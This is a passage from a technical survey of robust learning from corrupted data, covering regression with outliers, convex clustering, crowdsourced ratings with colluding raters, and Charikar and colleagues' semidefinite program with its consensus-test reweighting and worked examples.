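All these guarantees depend on the adversary not changing the features. In the five-point example, suppose the first four points are still at (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 6) and (4, 8), but the adversary now places the fifth at x = 100 with response 0. With λ = 1, the four good points can pull with a total force of at most 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10. The fifth point has a residual of −100w and pulls back with a force of 100 × 100w until that residual is clipped. The forces balance at w = 0.001.

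The fitted line is almost flat and misses the bad point by only 0.1, so the bad point gets no offset. All four good points get offsets, ranging from about 1 to about 7. The program returns this solution because its objective value is about 18, compared with 199.5 for the true slope. Adjusting λ does not help. Median regression gives a slope of exactly 0, and least squares gives nearly the same answer. An adversary can do this to a dataset of any size by placing one point far enough out.

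She and Owen found the same failure on a standard artificial dataset of 75 points, built by Hawkins, Bradu and Kass. Points 1 to 10 are outliers, with true offsets of 10, and points 11 to 14 are good but have extreme features. The convex program gave points 11 to 14 offsets between −7.6 and −9.7 and gave all the others zero. No choice of λ corrected this. They then changed how the algorithm computes offsets from residuals. Both versions set small residuals to zero, but the original subtracts λ from large ones, while the modified version leaves them unchanged. The modified version found offsets between 9.7 and 10.8 for the ten outliers and zero for the rest. But it corresponds to a non-convex problem, so its result can depend on the starting point. She and Owen generally recommend starting it from another robust fit.

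d'Orsi and colleagues show precisely what the features must satisfy. For fixed features and independent, symmetric noise, their guarantee holds if no direction exists in which a few points dominate. In symbols, for every w, any set of C·d/α² points accounts for at most 81 per cent of Σ⟨w, x_i⟩². The point at x = 100 alone accounts for 99.7 per cent.

A learner can discard points with extreme features before fitting. Dalalyan and Thompson sketch an analysis of this approach, dropping every point with a coordinate above about √(2 log(nd)). If m corrupted points remain, the extra error is of order σm^1.5/n up to logarithmic factors, and m can be at most of order √n. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, this is 0.1σ, ten times the 0.01σ for corrupted responses alone. Because the filter checks each coordinate separately, the remaining corrupted points can still line up along a direction spread over many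 coordinates. Handling corrupted features when most points are corrupted requires much stronger methods.

### A full vector for each point

An offset can correct only a response. Sum-of-norms clustering, also called convex clustering, gives each point x_i a complete parameter vector w_i and solves

minimise ½ Σ ‖w_i − x_i‖² + λ Σ ‖w_i − w_j‖,

where the second sum runs over all pairs i < j. Points whose vectors coincide at the minimum form a cluster. At λ = 0 every point is its own cluster, and for large λ all the vectors merge at the overall mean. Because the penalty uses distances rather than squared distances, vectors can become exactly equal at intermediate values of λ, for the same reason that small residuals get offsets of exactly zero.

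*Randomly Projected Convex Clustering Model* (2023) restates a recovery theorem by Sun and colleagues, which also allows different weights for different pairs. With equal weights, the program recovers the intended clusters exactly if λ satisfies two conditions:

- λ is at least (diameter of the cluster)/(its size), for every cluster;
- λ is less than (distance between the two means)/(2n − the two sizes), for every pair of clusters.

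For two clusters of n/2 points, some λ satisfies both when the means are more than two diameters apart. For ten equal clusters, as can occur at α = 0.1, the required separation is 18 diameters. In the two-cluster case, an adversary can raise the theorem's required separation from two diameters to about six by adding a single point halfway between the clusters, because that point has to count as a cluster of its own.

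The theorem also fails for a Gaussian mixture as the sample grows, because the diameter of each cluster grows without limit and the gaps between clusters fill up. *Recovery of a mixture of Gaussians by sum-of-norms clustering* (2019) uses a different argument to show that the equal-weight program can still recover the mixture for any number of samples. Such results guarantee recovery only for points within a fixed number of standard deviations of their cluster's mean. *Re-embedding data to strengthen recovery guarantees of clustering* (2023) first moves the data so that distances within a cluster become much smaller than distances between clusters, and then runs the same program.

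In high dimensions, even an error bound measured in diameters is large. Two draws from a Gaussian in 10,000 dimensions are typically about 141σ apart, so 18 diameters is more than 2,500σ, compared with an error of about 9σ for the search over stable sets. Pairwise distances, unlike the spread S, add up the noise from all the coordinates, regardless of direction. The semidefinite program of Charikar and colleagues keeps a vector for every point but takes direction into account by penalising the size of an ellipse around all the vectors.

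## Crowdsourced ratings with a row for each rater

Crowdsourced ratings are another problem in which each source of data can have its own parameter vector. In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) consider n raters and m items. The quality of item j is the project manager's opinion of it, a number z_j between 0 and 1. At least αn raters are reliable, meaning that their ratings match the manager's on average and their errors are independent. The others may submit anything, collude, and know exactly how the reliable raters behave. Each rater rates about k random items, and the manager rates about k₀.

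The manager wants the βm best items, and succeeds with tolerance q if the average quality of the chosen items is within q of the best possible. If every item is either good (quality 1) or bad (quality 0), and a share β is good, success means that at most a share q of the chosen items is bad.

Each rater is one data point and defines one loss function. Let A_i be the row of rater i's ratings, with zeros for the items that i did not rate. The parameter w is a selection of items, with entries between 0 and 1 that add up to at most βm. Rater i's loss function is −⟨A_i, w⟩, which is low when w selects the items that rater i liked.

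The manager cannot find the reliable raters by comparing raters in pairs, because the ratings are too sparse. With 100,000 items and k = 100, two raters share only 0.1 items on average.

### The program and the nuclear norm

Steinhardt and colleagues let M be an n × m matrix whose i-th row is a selection for rater i, and solve

maximise Σ A_ij M_ij over M, subject to

- 0 ≤ M_ij ≤ 1 for every i and j;
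- Σ_j M_ij ≤ βm for every rater i;
- ‖M‖_* ≤ (2/(αq))·√(αβnm).

Without the last constraint, each row would depend only on one rater's ratings and would contain no information about the items that rater skipped. The nuclear norm ‖M‖_* is the sum of the singular values of M. It is a convex substitute for the rank, the number of non-zero singular values, just as the total size of the offsets in regression was a substitute for their number.

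The nuclear norm is small when raters make the same selection. Suppose 100 raters select 25 items each. If they all select the same 25, the selected entries form a 100 × 25 block of ones, which has a single non-zero singular value, √(100 × 25) = 50. If no two raters select the same item, each row contributes a singular value of √25 = 5, and the nuclear norm is 500. A limit on the nuclear norm therefore favours matrices in which many rows are alike, so the program can fill in a rater's missing opinions from the ratings of similar raters.

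When all αn reliable raters select the same βm items, their rows have nuclear norm √(αβnm). The limit has to be larger than this because colluding raters can create blocks that look like the reliable one. Steinhardt and colleagues describe an attack in which the raters and the items are each split into 1/α equal blocks. Every rater gives full marks to one block of items and slightly lower marks to the rest. Only one block of raters is reliable, but the data are symmetric, so the limit has to allow a solution that includes all 1/α blocks. The program's limit is 2/q times what this attack requires. At α = q = 0.1, it is 200 times the norm of the reliable block, while the attack requires only 10 times. The proof uses the extra factor, but Steinhardt and colleagues don't know whether it is necessary.

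The limit on row sums prevents a different attack. Suppose the program had no such limit and subtracted ½ from each rating, so as to select every item rated above ½. A group of 3αβn spammers could give full marks to the same random half of the items. Selecting those items for the group would add ¾αβnm to the objective, and the selected block would have nuclear norm √(1.5αβnm). The reliable block adds ½αβnm and has nuclear norm √(αβnm). The spammers' block therefore adds about 22 per cent more to the objective per unit of nuclear norm, so the program would select it first. At α = β = 0.1 there could be 30 such groups.

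### Why colluders barely move the reliable rows

The proof first bounds the effect of noise in the reliable ratings. It compares the observed ratings with a matrix in which each reliable rater's entries equal their expected values. For any M, replacing the observed ratings with this matrix changes the objective by at most ‖M‖_* times the largest singular value of the noise. That singular value is at most C√k, for some constant C, provided no rater or item has far more ratings than average. The manager ensures this by cancelling random assignments that would take a rater or an item above 2k ratings.

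The reliable raters can contribute at most about αβkn to the objective. The noise is at most a fraction q/2 of this if

C√k · (2/(αq))·√(αβnm) ≤ (q/2)·αβkn, that is, k ≥ 16C² · (m/n) / (βα³q⁴).

This is why the number of ratings per rater appears in the final guarantee. Two of the four powers of q come from the extra factor 2/q in the nuclear-norm limit.

The colluders' ratings remain arbitrary. Every other constraint applies to one row at a time, so colluders can influence the reliable rows only through the shared limit on the nuclear norm. Making the reliable rows worse could free some nuclear norm for the colluders' rows. To bound this effect, Steinhardt and colleagues use convex duality, which replaces the limit with a penalty of μ per unit of nuclear norm. Apart from noise, all the raters together can add at most βkn to the objective. So μ is at most qk√(αβn/m), because at that value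 the penalty on any matrix over the limit would exceed what the matrix adds. A looser limit gives a smaller μ, which is why the proof needs the factor 2/q.

The loss that colluders can cause in the reliable rows is at most μ times the size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of squared entries. Since the entries lie between 0 and 1 and each row sums to at most βm, the size is at most √(2αβnm). The loss is therefore at most

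qk√(αβn/m) · √(2αβnm) = √2·q·αβkn,

or a fraction √2·q of what the reliable raters can contribute. Adding the noise, the reliable rows are on average within (1 + √2)q of the best selection, whatever the colluders submit.

### How the manager's ratings select the items

The solution may still contain several large groups of similar rows, so the manager's ratings are needed to choose among them. The manager rates k₀ random items after everyone else has finished, so the colluders cannot adapt to these ratings. The score of each row of M is the sum of the manager's ratings, weighted by the row's entries. The manager keeps the αn rows with the highest scores and averages them.

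These rows need not belong to reliable raters. A colluder's row does no harm if it selects items that the manager likes, and the αn best rows score at least as well as the reliable ones. A large set of rows is unlikely to score well by luck, though a few rows may. Because the manager averages over αn rows, k₀ has to grow only with log(1/α), not log n.

The averaged row has fractional entries, so the manager uses random rounding to turn it into a set. She lays the items end to end along a line, giving each a length equal to its entry. She then draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and takes the items that lie at u, u + 1, u + 2 and so on. No item is longer than 1, so none appears twice, and each appears with probability equal to its entry. The manager checks the set against a second batch of ratings and draws again if it is clearly worse than the averaged row.

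### What the guarantee costs

When there are as many items as raters, the method succeeds with probability at least 99 per cent if k is at least a constant times 1/(βα³q⁴) and k₀ is at least a constant times log(1/(αβq))/(βq²). Neither number grows with n. If m exceeds n, k also grows in proportion to m/n. Some increase is unavoidable, since someone has to rate every item. With both constants set to 1, the formulas give:

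| α | β | q | Ratings per rater | Ratings by the manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 10,000 | 150 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 160,000 | 740 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 20 million | 1,060 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100 million | 6,900 |

The true constants are probably larger. The paper gives no values for them, and C comes from a general theorem about random matrices. Reducing the error from (1 + √2)q to q also means using a smaller tolerance in the proof, which alone multiplies the required ratings per rater by about 34. Each rater can rate at most m items, so the bound in the last row applies only to datasets with at least 100 million items.

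The number of ratings needed from the manager is close to the minimum, since any method needs on the order of 1/(βq²) of them when α ≤ β. Steinhardt and colleagues doubt that the bound for the raters is optimal, and suggest that log(1/α)/(min(α, β)·q²) might be enough when m = n. For the last row of the table, that would be about 2,300 ratings instead of 100 million. The paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how many ratings the program needs in practice.

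### Who counts as reliable

The general theorem allows reliable raters to disagree with the manager about the scale. Let a_ij be the expected rating that rater i gives to item j. Reliable raters are (L, q₀)-monotonic if, whenever the manager prefers item j to item j′,

z_j − z_j′ ≤ L·(a_ij − a_ij′) + q₀.

So if the manager considers one item much better than another, every reliable rater must also rate it higher on average. A rater who halves every score satisfies this with L = 2. If items are either good or bad and a rater identifies them correctly with probability 3/5, the expected rating is 3/5 for a good item and 2/5 for a bad one, so L = 5.

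Weak agreement increases the number of ratings needed because the final error becomes (L + 1)q + q₀. With L = 5 and q₀ = 0, the manager has to run the method with a tolerance one sixth as large as the error they want, which by the formula requires 6⁴ = 1,296 times as many ratings per rater. If tastes differ so much that a reliable rater on average prefers an item the manager considers clearly worse, no value of L is enough, and q₀ has to be large enough to account for the difference.

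Peer grading fits this model closely. Students in an online course grade one another's work, some may collude to inflate their marks, and the instructor can grade only a few submissions. To get marks rather than a list of the best work, the instructor can repeat the method for several values of β and grade a few submissions in each band. But even the smallest workload in the table is 10,000 submissions per student, more than most courses have.

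Customer reviews, another of the paper's motivating examples, fit less well because the proof depends on assigning items at random, and customers choose what to review.

### Fewer ratings from each rater

For yes-or-no questions, *A Data Prism* reduced the ratings per rater from a multiple of 1/α³ to about log₂(1/α), at the cost of needing a huge number of raters. If reliable raters err with probability p, recovery is possible whenever

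α > 1/(2 − 2p)^k.

With ten ratings each and no errors, one reliable rater in 1,000 is enough. No method can do better. At k = 2, p = 0 and α = ¼, for example, the unreliable raters can split into three equal groups, each giving a different one of the three wrong pairs of answers. Every pair is then equally common, so the data contain no information about which is correct.

The algorithm is easiest to follow for k = 2 and p = 0. For each pair of questions, it rules out any combination of answers that at most a quarter of the raters gave. This always rules out at least one of the three false combinations and never the true one, since more than a quarter of the raters are reliable. If "yes, no" is ruled out, for example, a yes to the first question implies a yes to the second. Each question therefore has an answer that, if true, would determine the answers to at least half of the other questions.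 The algorithm guesses that this answer is false for every question and checks a random sample of the guesses against the truth. If the sampled guesses are all correct, nearly all the guesses are right. Otherwise, it has found a question whose true answer determines at least half of the others, and it repeats the process on the remaining questions.

This requires enough raters to cover every set of k questions, which is roughly m^k raters for m questions. At α = 0.1, four ratings per rater are enough, but 10,000 questions would need about 10¹⁶ raters.

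Zeng and Shen (2021), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, keep the workload moderate by learning a classifier that predicts an item's label from its features. Reliable workers may mislabel any item with probability up to η, so at most a share 1 − (1 − η)α of the workers can give the wrong label. If a larger share agrees on a label, it must be correct. Otherwise, each label has the support of at least a share (1 − η)α of the workers, so one query to a trusted expert exposes many wrong answers, and the learner drops the workers who gave them. For fixed α, both the number of expert queries and the average number of labels per item stay constant as the dataset grows. But η must be below α/16. At α = 0.2, reliable workers must be wrong less than 1.25 per cent of the time, far below the 40 per cent error rate in the example above.

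### Tests with planted colluders

Most practical methods for combining crowdsourced labels build on the Dawid–Skene model, in which workers err independently, each with fixed error rates. Collusion violates that independence, as the survey *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) points out. *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* (Kleindessner and Awasthi, 2018) showed how to estimate the workers' error rates consistently even when almost half of them collude perfectly. The guarantee requires most workers to answer most questions.

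Ma and Olshevsky (2020), in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, dropped this requirement. If each honest worker has a single error rate, a rescaled table of how often pairs of workers agree has rank one, and each entry is the product of the two workers' skills. Their algorithm estimates the skills repeatedly, discarding the most extreme values each time. Their theoretical guarantee allows only about 1/(2 log log n) of the n workers to be adversaries, which is 16 per cent for ten billion workers. In experiments on 17 public datasets with planted adversaries, the method had the lowest error on 16. On some large datasets it still worked when about half of the workers were adversaries.

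*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) addresses the case where most workers are adversaries by combining a nuclear norm with a small amount of trust, as the 2016 paper does. The method applies the nuclear norm to the table of agreement between workers, splits the workers into two groups, and keeps the group that contains one worker known to be honest. In tests on six real datasets with planted colluders who agreed on a wrong answer to 90 per cent of the questions, it was generally more accurate than majority voting, Dawid–Skene, and Ma and Olshevsky's algorithm, including when most workers were colluding.

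Traganitis and Giannakis give no theoretical guarantee. Their detector failed on synthetic data when colluders imitated honest workers on most questions and coordinated their answers on only a few. It put all the workers into one group and detected no adversaries. Neither set of experiments included the 2016 program, whose guarantee also covers such colluders.

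## A semidefinite program with a parameter for each loss

The regression program gave every data point an offset, and the crowdsourcing program gave every rater a row of a matrix. Charikar and colleagues extended the idea to arbitrary convex losses by giving each loss f_i its own full parameter vector w_i from the permitted set H. If the vectors were chosen independently, each w_i would minimise its own loss, so in mean estimation it would equal the data point x_i, noise included. The program therefore needs a penalty that keeps the vectors close together without letting the bad losses pull the good vectors towards theirs.

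A rating lies between 0 and 1, which limits how much one colluder can add to the objective, but an adversary can make a convex loss arbitrarily steep. If the adversary submits 10¹⁰⁰·‖w − v‖² for some target v, no reasonable penalty will keep that loss's parameter vector away from v. The method therefore has a second part, which checks for outliers after each fit and lowers their weights.

The learner supplies α, r and an upper bound on the gradient spread S, and gives every loss the weight c_i = 1. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

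1. Using the current weights, fit vectors ŵ_1, …, ŵ_n and a matrix Ŷ that describes an ellipse around them.
2. If the trace of Ŷ is at most 6r²/α, stop and return the vectors and the ellipse.
3. Otherwise, score each loss by how little support it has from the others, lower the weights accordingly, and go back to step 1.

### One ellipse around all the parameters

The first step solves

minimise Σ c_i f_i(w_i) + λ tr(Y) over w_1, …, w_n and Y,

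subject to w_i w_iᵀ ⪯ Y for every i.

Here Y is a symmetric d × d matrix, and w_i w_iᵀ ⪯ Y means that Y − w_i w_iᵀ has no negative eigenvalues. If Y is invertible, this is the same as w_iᵀ Y⁻¹ w_i ≤ 1. All the vectors w_i then lie in one ellipsoid centred at zero. Its half-widths are the square roots of the eigenvalues of Y, so tr(Y) is the sum of the squared half-widths.

The constraint looks quadratic, but Charikar and colleagues point out that it is convex. It holds exactly when the (d + 1) × (d + 1) matrix

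[ Y w_i ; w_iᵀ 1 ]

has no negative eigenvalues, and the entries of that matrix are linear in the unknowns.

The penalty mainly depends on how many different directions the vectors use and how far they extend in each. For example, vectors of length r along k perpendicular axes need a trace of kr². The penalty does not measure how far apart the vectors are, because the ellipse is centred at zero. If all the vectors equal w, the smallest possible trace is ‖w‖², and replacing half of them with −w does not change it.

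The price of one unit of trace is

λ = √(8α)·nS/r.

With this penalty weight, a trace of r² adds √(8α)·nSr to the objective. This comes to √8·Sr/√α for each of the αn good losses, which has the same form as the error bound derived in the next section.

For a fixed Y, the program splits into n separate problems, and each ŵ_i is the point in the ellipse where f_i is smallest. The bad losses can therefore influence the good vectors only by changing Y, and with it the ellipse.

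The adversary gains little by making the ellipse too narrow. The total trace has no fixed limit, so the program can always widen the ellipse to include w*, which adds at most λr² to the objective. In the crowdsourcing program, by contrast, colluders and reliable raters had to share a fixed amount of nuclear norm. The greater danger is an ellipse that is too wide, because the good vectors can then fit the noise in their own losses.

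### How the trace controls every group of losses

The crowdsourcing program limited the nuclear norm of the whole matrix of selections. The ellipse does this for every group of losses at the same time. For any set T of losses, let W_T be the matrix whose columns are the vectors w_i with i in T. Charikar and colleagues show that

tr(Y) ≥ ‖W_T‖_*² / |T|,

where ‖W_T‖_* is the nuclear norm (they call it the trace norm) and |T| is the number of losses in T.

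A short proof uses the fact that the nuclear norm of W_T is the largest value of Σ ⟨w_i, z_i⟩ over all matrices with columns z_i and no singular value above 1. Since w_i lies in the ellipse, ⟨w_i, z_i⟩² is at most z_iᵀ Y z_i. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

Σ ⟨w_i, z_i⟩ ≤ √|T| · √(Σ z_iᵀ Y z_i),

and the sum under the last root is at most tr(Y), because the singular values of the matrix of z_i are at most 1. Squaring both sides gives the result.

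For example, take 1,000 vectors of length 1, of which 980 are identical and the other 20 each point along an axis of their own. The nuclear norm of the whole matrix is √980 + 20, or about 51.3, so its square divided by 1,000 is about 2.6. The 20 stray vectors raise this value only from 1, which it would be if all the vectors were identical, to 2.6, but they raise the trace of the ellipse from 1 to 21. The inequality reflects the full increase when T consists of the 20 stray vectors and one of the others, because the nuclear norm is then 21, and 21²/21 = 21.

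Charikar and colleagues believe that such local control could improve spectral methods, which use eigenvalues or singular values, even without an adversary. However, a few bad losses can stretch the ellipse, and the consensus test has to handle this.

### The consensus test

If f_i is a good loss, many other losses should resemble it, and their fitted vectors should also suit f_i. The test checks whether this is so. For each loss, it finds the consensus parameter w̃_i by solving

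minimise f_i(w̃_i) over the weights a_i1, …, a_in,

where w̃_i = Σ_j a_ij ŵ_j, Σ_j a_ij = 1 and 0 ≤ a_ij ≤ 2/(αn).

The upper limit on the weights forces the average to include at least αn/2 of the fitted vectors. A loss with few allies has to include vectors that do not suit it. Its score is the resulting increase in loss,

z_i = f_i(w̃_i) − f_i(ŵ_i).

A loss that still has positive weight cannot have a negative score, because ŵ_i minimizes f_i over the ellipse and the average w̃_i also lies in the ellipse, as all the ŵ_j do.

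The required group has αn/2 members instead of αn because the weights of good losses can also fall, though their total never drops below αn/2, as the next section shows. If we average the good vectors in proportion to their current weights, no vector's share exceeds 2/(αn). This average is therefore always available as a consensus parameter, and a good loss gets a high score only if the average is a poor parameter for it.

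Next, the algorithm finds z_max, the highest score among the losses that still have positive weight, and updates

c_i ← c_i · (1 − z_i/z_max).

A loss with a score of zero keeps its weight, one with half the maximum score has its weight halved, and the loss with the highest score is removed. So each round removes at least one loss. Since the total weight of the good losses stays at αn/2 or more, there are at most n − αn/2 rounds.

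The scores also identify the losses responsible for a large ellipse. The consensus parameters always fit inside an ellipse of trace 2r²/α, so they are a feasible solution to the program. If the optimal trace exceeds 6r²/α, the separate vectors must therefore reduce the total loss by more than 4λr²/α relative to the consensus parameters. The weighted scores measure exactly this reduction.

The limit of 6r²/α on the trace is also large enough to allow several competing answers. The earlier search for stable sets returned fewer than 2/α means. Even if these all have length r and are perpendicular to one another, they require a trace of less than 2r²/α, which is a third of the limit.

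Charikar and colleagues describe the whole procedure as solving a "tainted" problem and cleaning up afterwards. In 2016, Diakonikolas and colleagues proposed an algorithm that instead starts from a clean problem, which the learner cannot see because it depends on p*, and makes progress on it anyway. Charikar and colleagues concede that another method from the same work, which filters outliers along the direction of greatest variance, seems to remove them more precisely than theirs.

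### A worked example with 1,000 losses

Suppose half of n = 1,000 losses are good, so α = ½, and H is the ball of radius r = 1. Every good loss is ½‖w − e₀‖², where e₀ is the unit vector along the first axis, so w* = e₀. The good losses are identical, so their true spread is zero, but the learner supplies the bound S = 0.01. Then λ = 20, and the limit on the trace is 12.

The adversary's losses pull towards unit vectors e_1, e_2 and so on along other axes. Because the axes are perpendicular, the program can treat each one separately. If m losses of the form s‖w − e_j‖² share an axis, their vectors all end up at t·e_j, where t minimises ms(1 − t)² + λt². This gives

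t = ms/(ms + λ),

and the group adds t² to the trace. For the good losses, ms = 250, so t = 250/270, or about 0.93. They add 0.86 to the trace. The penalty thus pulls them slightly towards zero even without an attack.

The table compares four attacks, each with 500 bad losses:

| Bad losses | Form | Trace of Ŷ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 on each of 20 axes | 800‖w − e_j‖² | 20.8 | All removed in one round |
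| 25 on each of 20 axes | ½‖w − e_j‖² | 3.8 | None removed |
| 45 or 46 on each of 11 axes | 800‖w − e_j‖² | 11.8 | None removed |
| 250 on each of 2 axes | 800‖w − e_j‖² | 2.9 | None removed |

In the first attack, the bad vectors almost reach their targets, with t = 20,000/20,020. Each axis adds about 1 to the trace, which exceeds the limit, so the algorithm runs the consensus test. No vector may have a weight above 2/(αn) = 0.004. A good loss can spread its average over 250 vectors identical to its own, so its score is 0. A bad loss has only 25 suitable vectors, including its own, with a total weight of at most 0.1. The remaining 0.9 must go to vectors on other axes. The best such average is at a squared distance of about 0.85 from e_j, so the score is about 800 × 0.85 = 680. All the bad losses have this score, which is the maximum, and their weights drop to zero together. The second fit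 has a trace of 0.86, and the algorithm stops.

This attack did not move the good vectors, because the good losses had no noise to fit. A wide ellipse does harm when the good losses differ slightly. Suppose half of them have their minimum at e₀ + 0.01e_1 and the other half at e₀ − 0.01e_1, so that the true spread is 0.01. Without the bad losses, the good vectors stay exactly on the first axis, because leaving it would increase the trace penalty by more than it would reduce the loss. With the bad losses, the ellipse is already wide along e_1, and each good vector shifts in that direction by about 94 per cent of the error in its own loss. In thousands of dimensions, many small errors of this kind can add up to a long vector.

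The second attack uses the same axes, but its losses are no steeper than the good ones. Since 25 such losses cannot outweigh the trace penalty, their vectors cover only 38 per cent of the distance to their targets. The adversary needs steep losses to stretch the ellipse along many axes, but the score grows with steepness, so steep losses also lose weight fastest.

The algorithm often stops before removing every bad loss. If the first attack used the factor 800 on ten axes and 400 on the other ten, the scores would be about 680 and 340. The first round would remove the steeper losses and halve the weights of the others. The next fit would have a trace of 10.8, so the algorithm would stop with 250 bad losses still at half weight.

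In the third attack, every group is far too small to pass the consensus test, and each bad loss would score between 580 and 590. But the algorithm does not run the test, because the trace is just under 12. The ellipse may contain this many false directions because it is still small relative to a high-dimensional space. For α = ½ and d = 10,000, the ellipse has a trace of at most 12r², while the ball of radius r has a trace of 10,000r².

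The groups in the fourth attack would pass the test even if the algorithm ran it. Each group has 250 members, exactly enough to form its own consensus, so all the scores would be zero. The good vectors remain at 0.93e₀, and the output contains three different answers. Here the learner could find the right answer by counting members, because only one group has αn = 500. If the adversary put all 500 bad losses on one axis, counting would not help, because the two groups would be the same size.

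### Problems with few dimensions

When d is at most 6/α, the algorithm never runs the consensus test. The ball of radius r contains every permitted vector and has trace dr², so the smallest ellipse around the fitted vectors has trace at most dr², which is within the limit for these values of d. In the example, the threshold is 12 dimensions, so the good axis and 11 bad ones fit within the limit, but a twelfth bad axis triggers the test. At α = 0.1, the threshold is 60 dimensions.

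In such problems the algorithm solves the program once and returns, whatever the adversary has submitted. The guarantee still applies, because its proof requires only that the trace be small. But the ellipse may fill the whole ball, so it gives the learner little information about where w* is. The method is useful mainly when there are many more dimensions than plausible answers.

### Protecting the good losses

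The reweighting rule can take up to half of the total weight of the good losses. That does not invalidate the guarantee, but Charikar and colleagues also give a version that removes almost none of it. For a small slack δ, let S_δ be the largest gradient spread in any subset containing at least a share δ of the good losses. The modified rule subtracts a buffer

τ = S_δ·(3√tr(Ŷ) + 9r)

from every score and replaces negative results with zero. A loss keeps its full weight until its score exceeds τ. With this rule, the good losses lose at most a share δ/2 of their total weight.

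In the first attack, if S_δ is also 0.01, the buffer is about 0.23, far below the bad scores of 680. But the proof for the modified rule applies only while the trace is above 35r²/α. That raises the limit in the example from 12 to 70, so the first attack would pass without a test. The learner keeps more of the good data but must accept a larger ellipse. The paper's later results don't depend on this version.

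### Choosing α, S and r

The algorithm does not estimate any of its three inputs. The spread S depends only on the good losses, which the learner cannot identify, so a bound on S must come from knowledge of the problem or from trusted data.

A bound that is too high makes the penalty too strong. If the learner in the example supplied S = 0.1, λ would be 200 and the good vectors would shrink from 0.93e₀ to 0.56e₀. A bound below the true spread makes the penalty too weak. The good vectors can then fit their own noise, and the proof no longer applies.

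Setting α below the true share of good losses is safe, as Charikar and colleagues note, but it weakens the protection. With α = ¼, the limit in the example would be 24, and the first attack, with a trace of 20.9, would not exceed it. Setting α too high is worse. If only 200 of the 1,000 losses were good and the learner set α = ½, the consensus test would require averages over at least 250 vectors, more than the 200 good losses could supply. Good losses could then score highly and lose their weight.

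The radius must be large enough for H to contain w*, but the error bound grows in proportion to the radius. For strongly convex losses, repeating the algorithm on smaller balls can remove this dependence, as a later section describes.

### The cost of running the program

A computer can solve the program in time polynomial in n and d if it can compute the gradients of the losses, but Charikar and colleagues do not specify the polynomial. The program's size gives some idea of the running time. The vectors have nd entries, Y has d(d + 1)/2 unknowns, and each of the n constraints involves a (d + 1) × (d + 1) matrix. The first attack in the example needs 21 dimensions, which means 21,000 vector entries, 231 unknowns in Y and 1,000 constraints on 22 × 22 matrices.

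For a mean in 10,000 dimensions with α = 0.1, the learner needs on the order of 100,000 points, so that there are as many good points as dimensions. The vectors together have a billion entries, and Y has about 50 million. There are 100,000 constraints, each on a matrix with about 100 million entries. The consensus test adds 100,000 smaller problems with 100,000 weights each. In the worst case the algorithm could repeat all this 95,000 times, although one round was enough in the example. For a fixed Y, computers could fit the vectors in parallel, but they would still have to find Y jointly.

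The 2017 paper gives pseudocode but no experiments. Later work on mean estimation looked for faster methods. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation via Iterative Multi-Filtering* (2020) claims to give the first practical algorithm for the problem with provably near-optimal error. The algorithm's running time is of order n²d/α², up to logarithmic factors, or about 10¹⁶ basic operations for the 10,000-dimensional problem, ignoring constants. The 2020 paper also cites a concurrent method, based on a different semidefinite program, whose running time is close to nd times a power of 1/α.

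Just reading the data takes time of order nd, so the concurrent method is close to the fastest possible for a fixed α. Semidefinite programming is therefore not inherently too slow. But both of these methods estimate only means, while the 2017 program accepts any convex losses.

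## Why the semidefinite program recovers a good parameter

The guarantee for the semidefinite program concerns a parameter that the learner never sees. When the algorithm stops, let

ŵ_avg = Σ c_i ŵ_i / Σ c_i,

where both sums run over the good losses only. Theorem 4.1 of the 2017 paper makes three claims:

- the excess loss f̄(ŵ_avg) − f̄(w*) is at most 18·Sr/√α;
- ŵ_avg lies in the ellipse described by Ŷ;
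- tr(Ŷ) is at most 6r²/α.

The learner cannot compute ŵ_avg without knowing which losses are good. It has only the ellipse, and does not know which point inside is a good parameter. Charikar and colleagues state in their main result, Theorem 2.2, that the learner can use the untrusted data to narrow the search from H to an ellipse with a trace of order r²/α, and that some point in this ellipse has an excess loss of order Sr/√α.

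The average of all n vectors can't replace ŵ_avg, because it can violate the theorem's bound. In the earlier example with 500 good losses ½‖w − e₀‖², r = 1 and S = 0.01, if the 500 bad losses are 800‖w + e₀‖², the program puts the good vectors almost exactly at e₀ and the bad ones almost exactly at −e₀. The trace is about 1, so the algorithm stops at once. The average of all 1,000 vectors is close to 0, which has an excess loss of ½. The theorem's bound is about 0.25, and ŵ_avg easily meets it.

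### Making room for w*

In ordinary learning theory, where every loss is good and all share one parameter, a proof of this kind shows that the fitted parameter does nearly as well as w* on the sample and that the sample resembles the population. The proof of Theorem 4.1 has the same two parts, but it must also handle the outliers and a separate parameter vector for each loss. From here on, sums run over the good losses unless marked "all".

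The fitted vectors and Ŷ minimise the program's objective, so no other permitted solution has a lower one. Consider the solution that moves every good vector to w*, leaves every bad vector where it is, and enlarges the ellipse from Ŷ to Ŷ + w*w*ᵀ. The larger ellipse contains both the old one and w*, so the program permits this. The bad losses contribute the same amount to both objectives and cancel, which leaves

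Σ c_i (f_i(ŵ_i) − f_i(w*)) ≤ λ‖w*‖² ≤ λr² = √(8α)·nSr.

The steepness of the bad losses does not matter here because the losses do not all share one parameter. If they did, moving it to w* would also change the bad losses, by an amount the adversary controls.

### How far the good vectors can follow their own noise

Each ŵ_i suits its own loss, but the theorem is about their average. By convexity,

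f_i(ŵ_avg) − f_i(ŵ_i) ≤ ⟨∇f_i(ŵ_avg), ŵ_avg − ŵ_i⟩.

Let Δ_i be the deviation ∇f_i(ŵ_avg) − ∇f̄(ŵ_avg). When we multiply by c_i and sum, we can replace ∇f_i by Δ_i, because ∇f̄(ŵ_avg) is the same for every loss and the weighted differences ŵ_avg − ŵ_i add up to zero. The error therefore depends only on how closely each good vector ŵ_i aligns with the noise Δ_i in its own gradient.

The matrix Hölder inequality limits this. It says that if we multiply two matrices entry by entry and add up the products, the total is at most the largest singular value of one matrix times the nuclear norm of the other. By the definition of S, the matrix of deviations has no singular value above √(αn)·S. By the inequality of the previous section, vectors w_i inside an ellipse Y have a nuclear norm of at most √(αn·tr(Y)). Since no weight exceeds 1,

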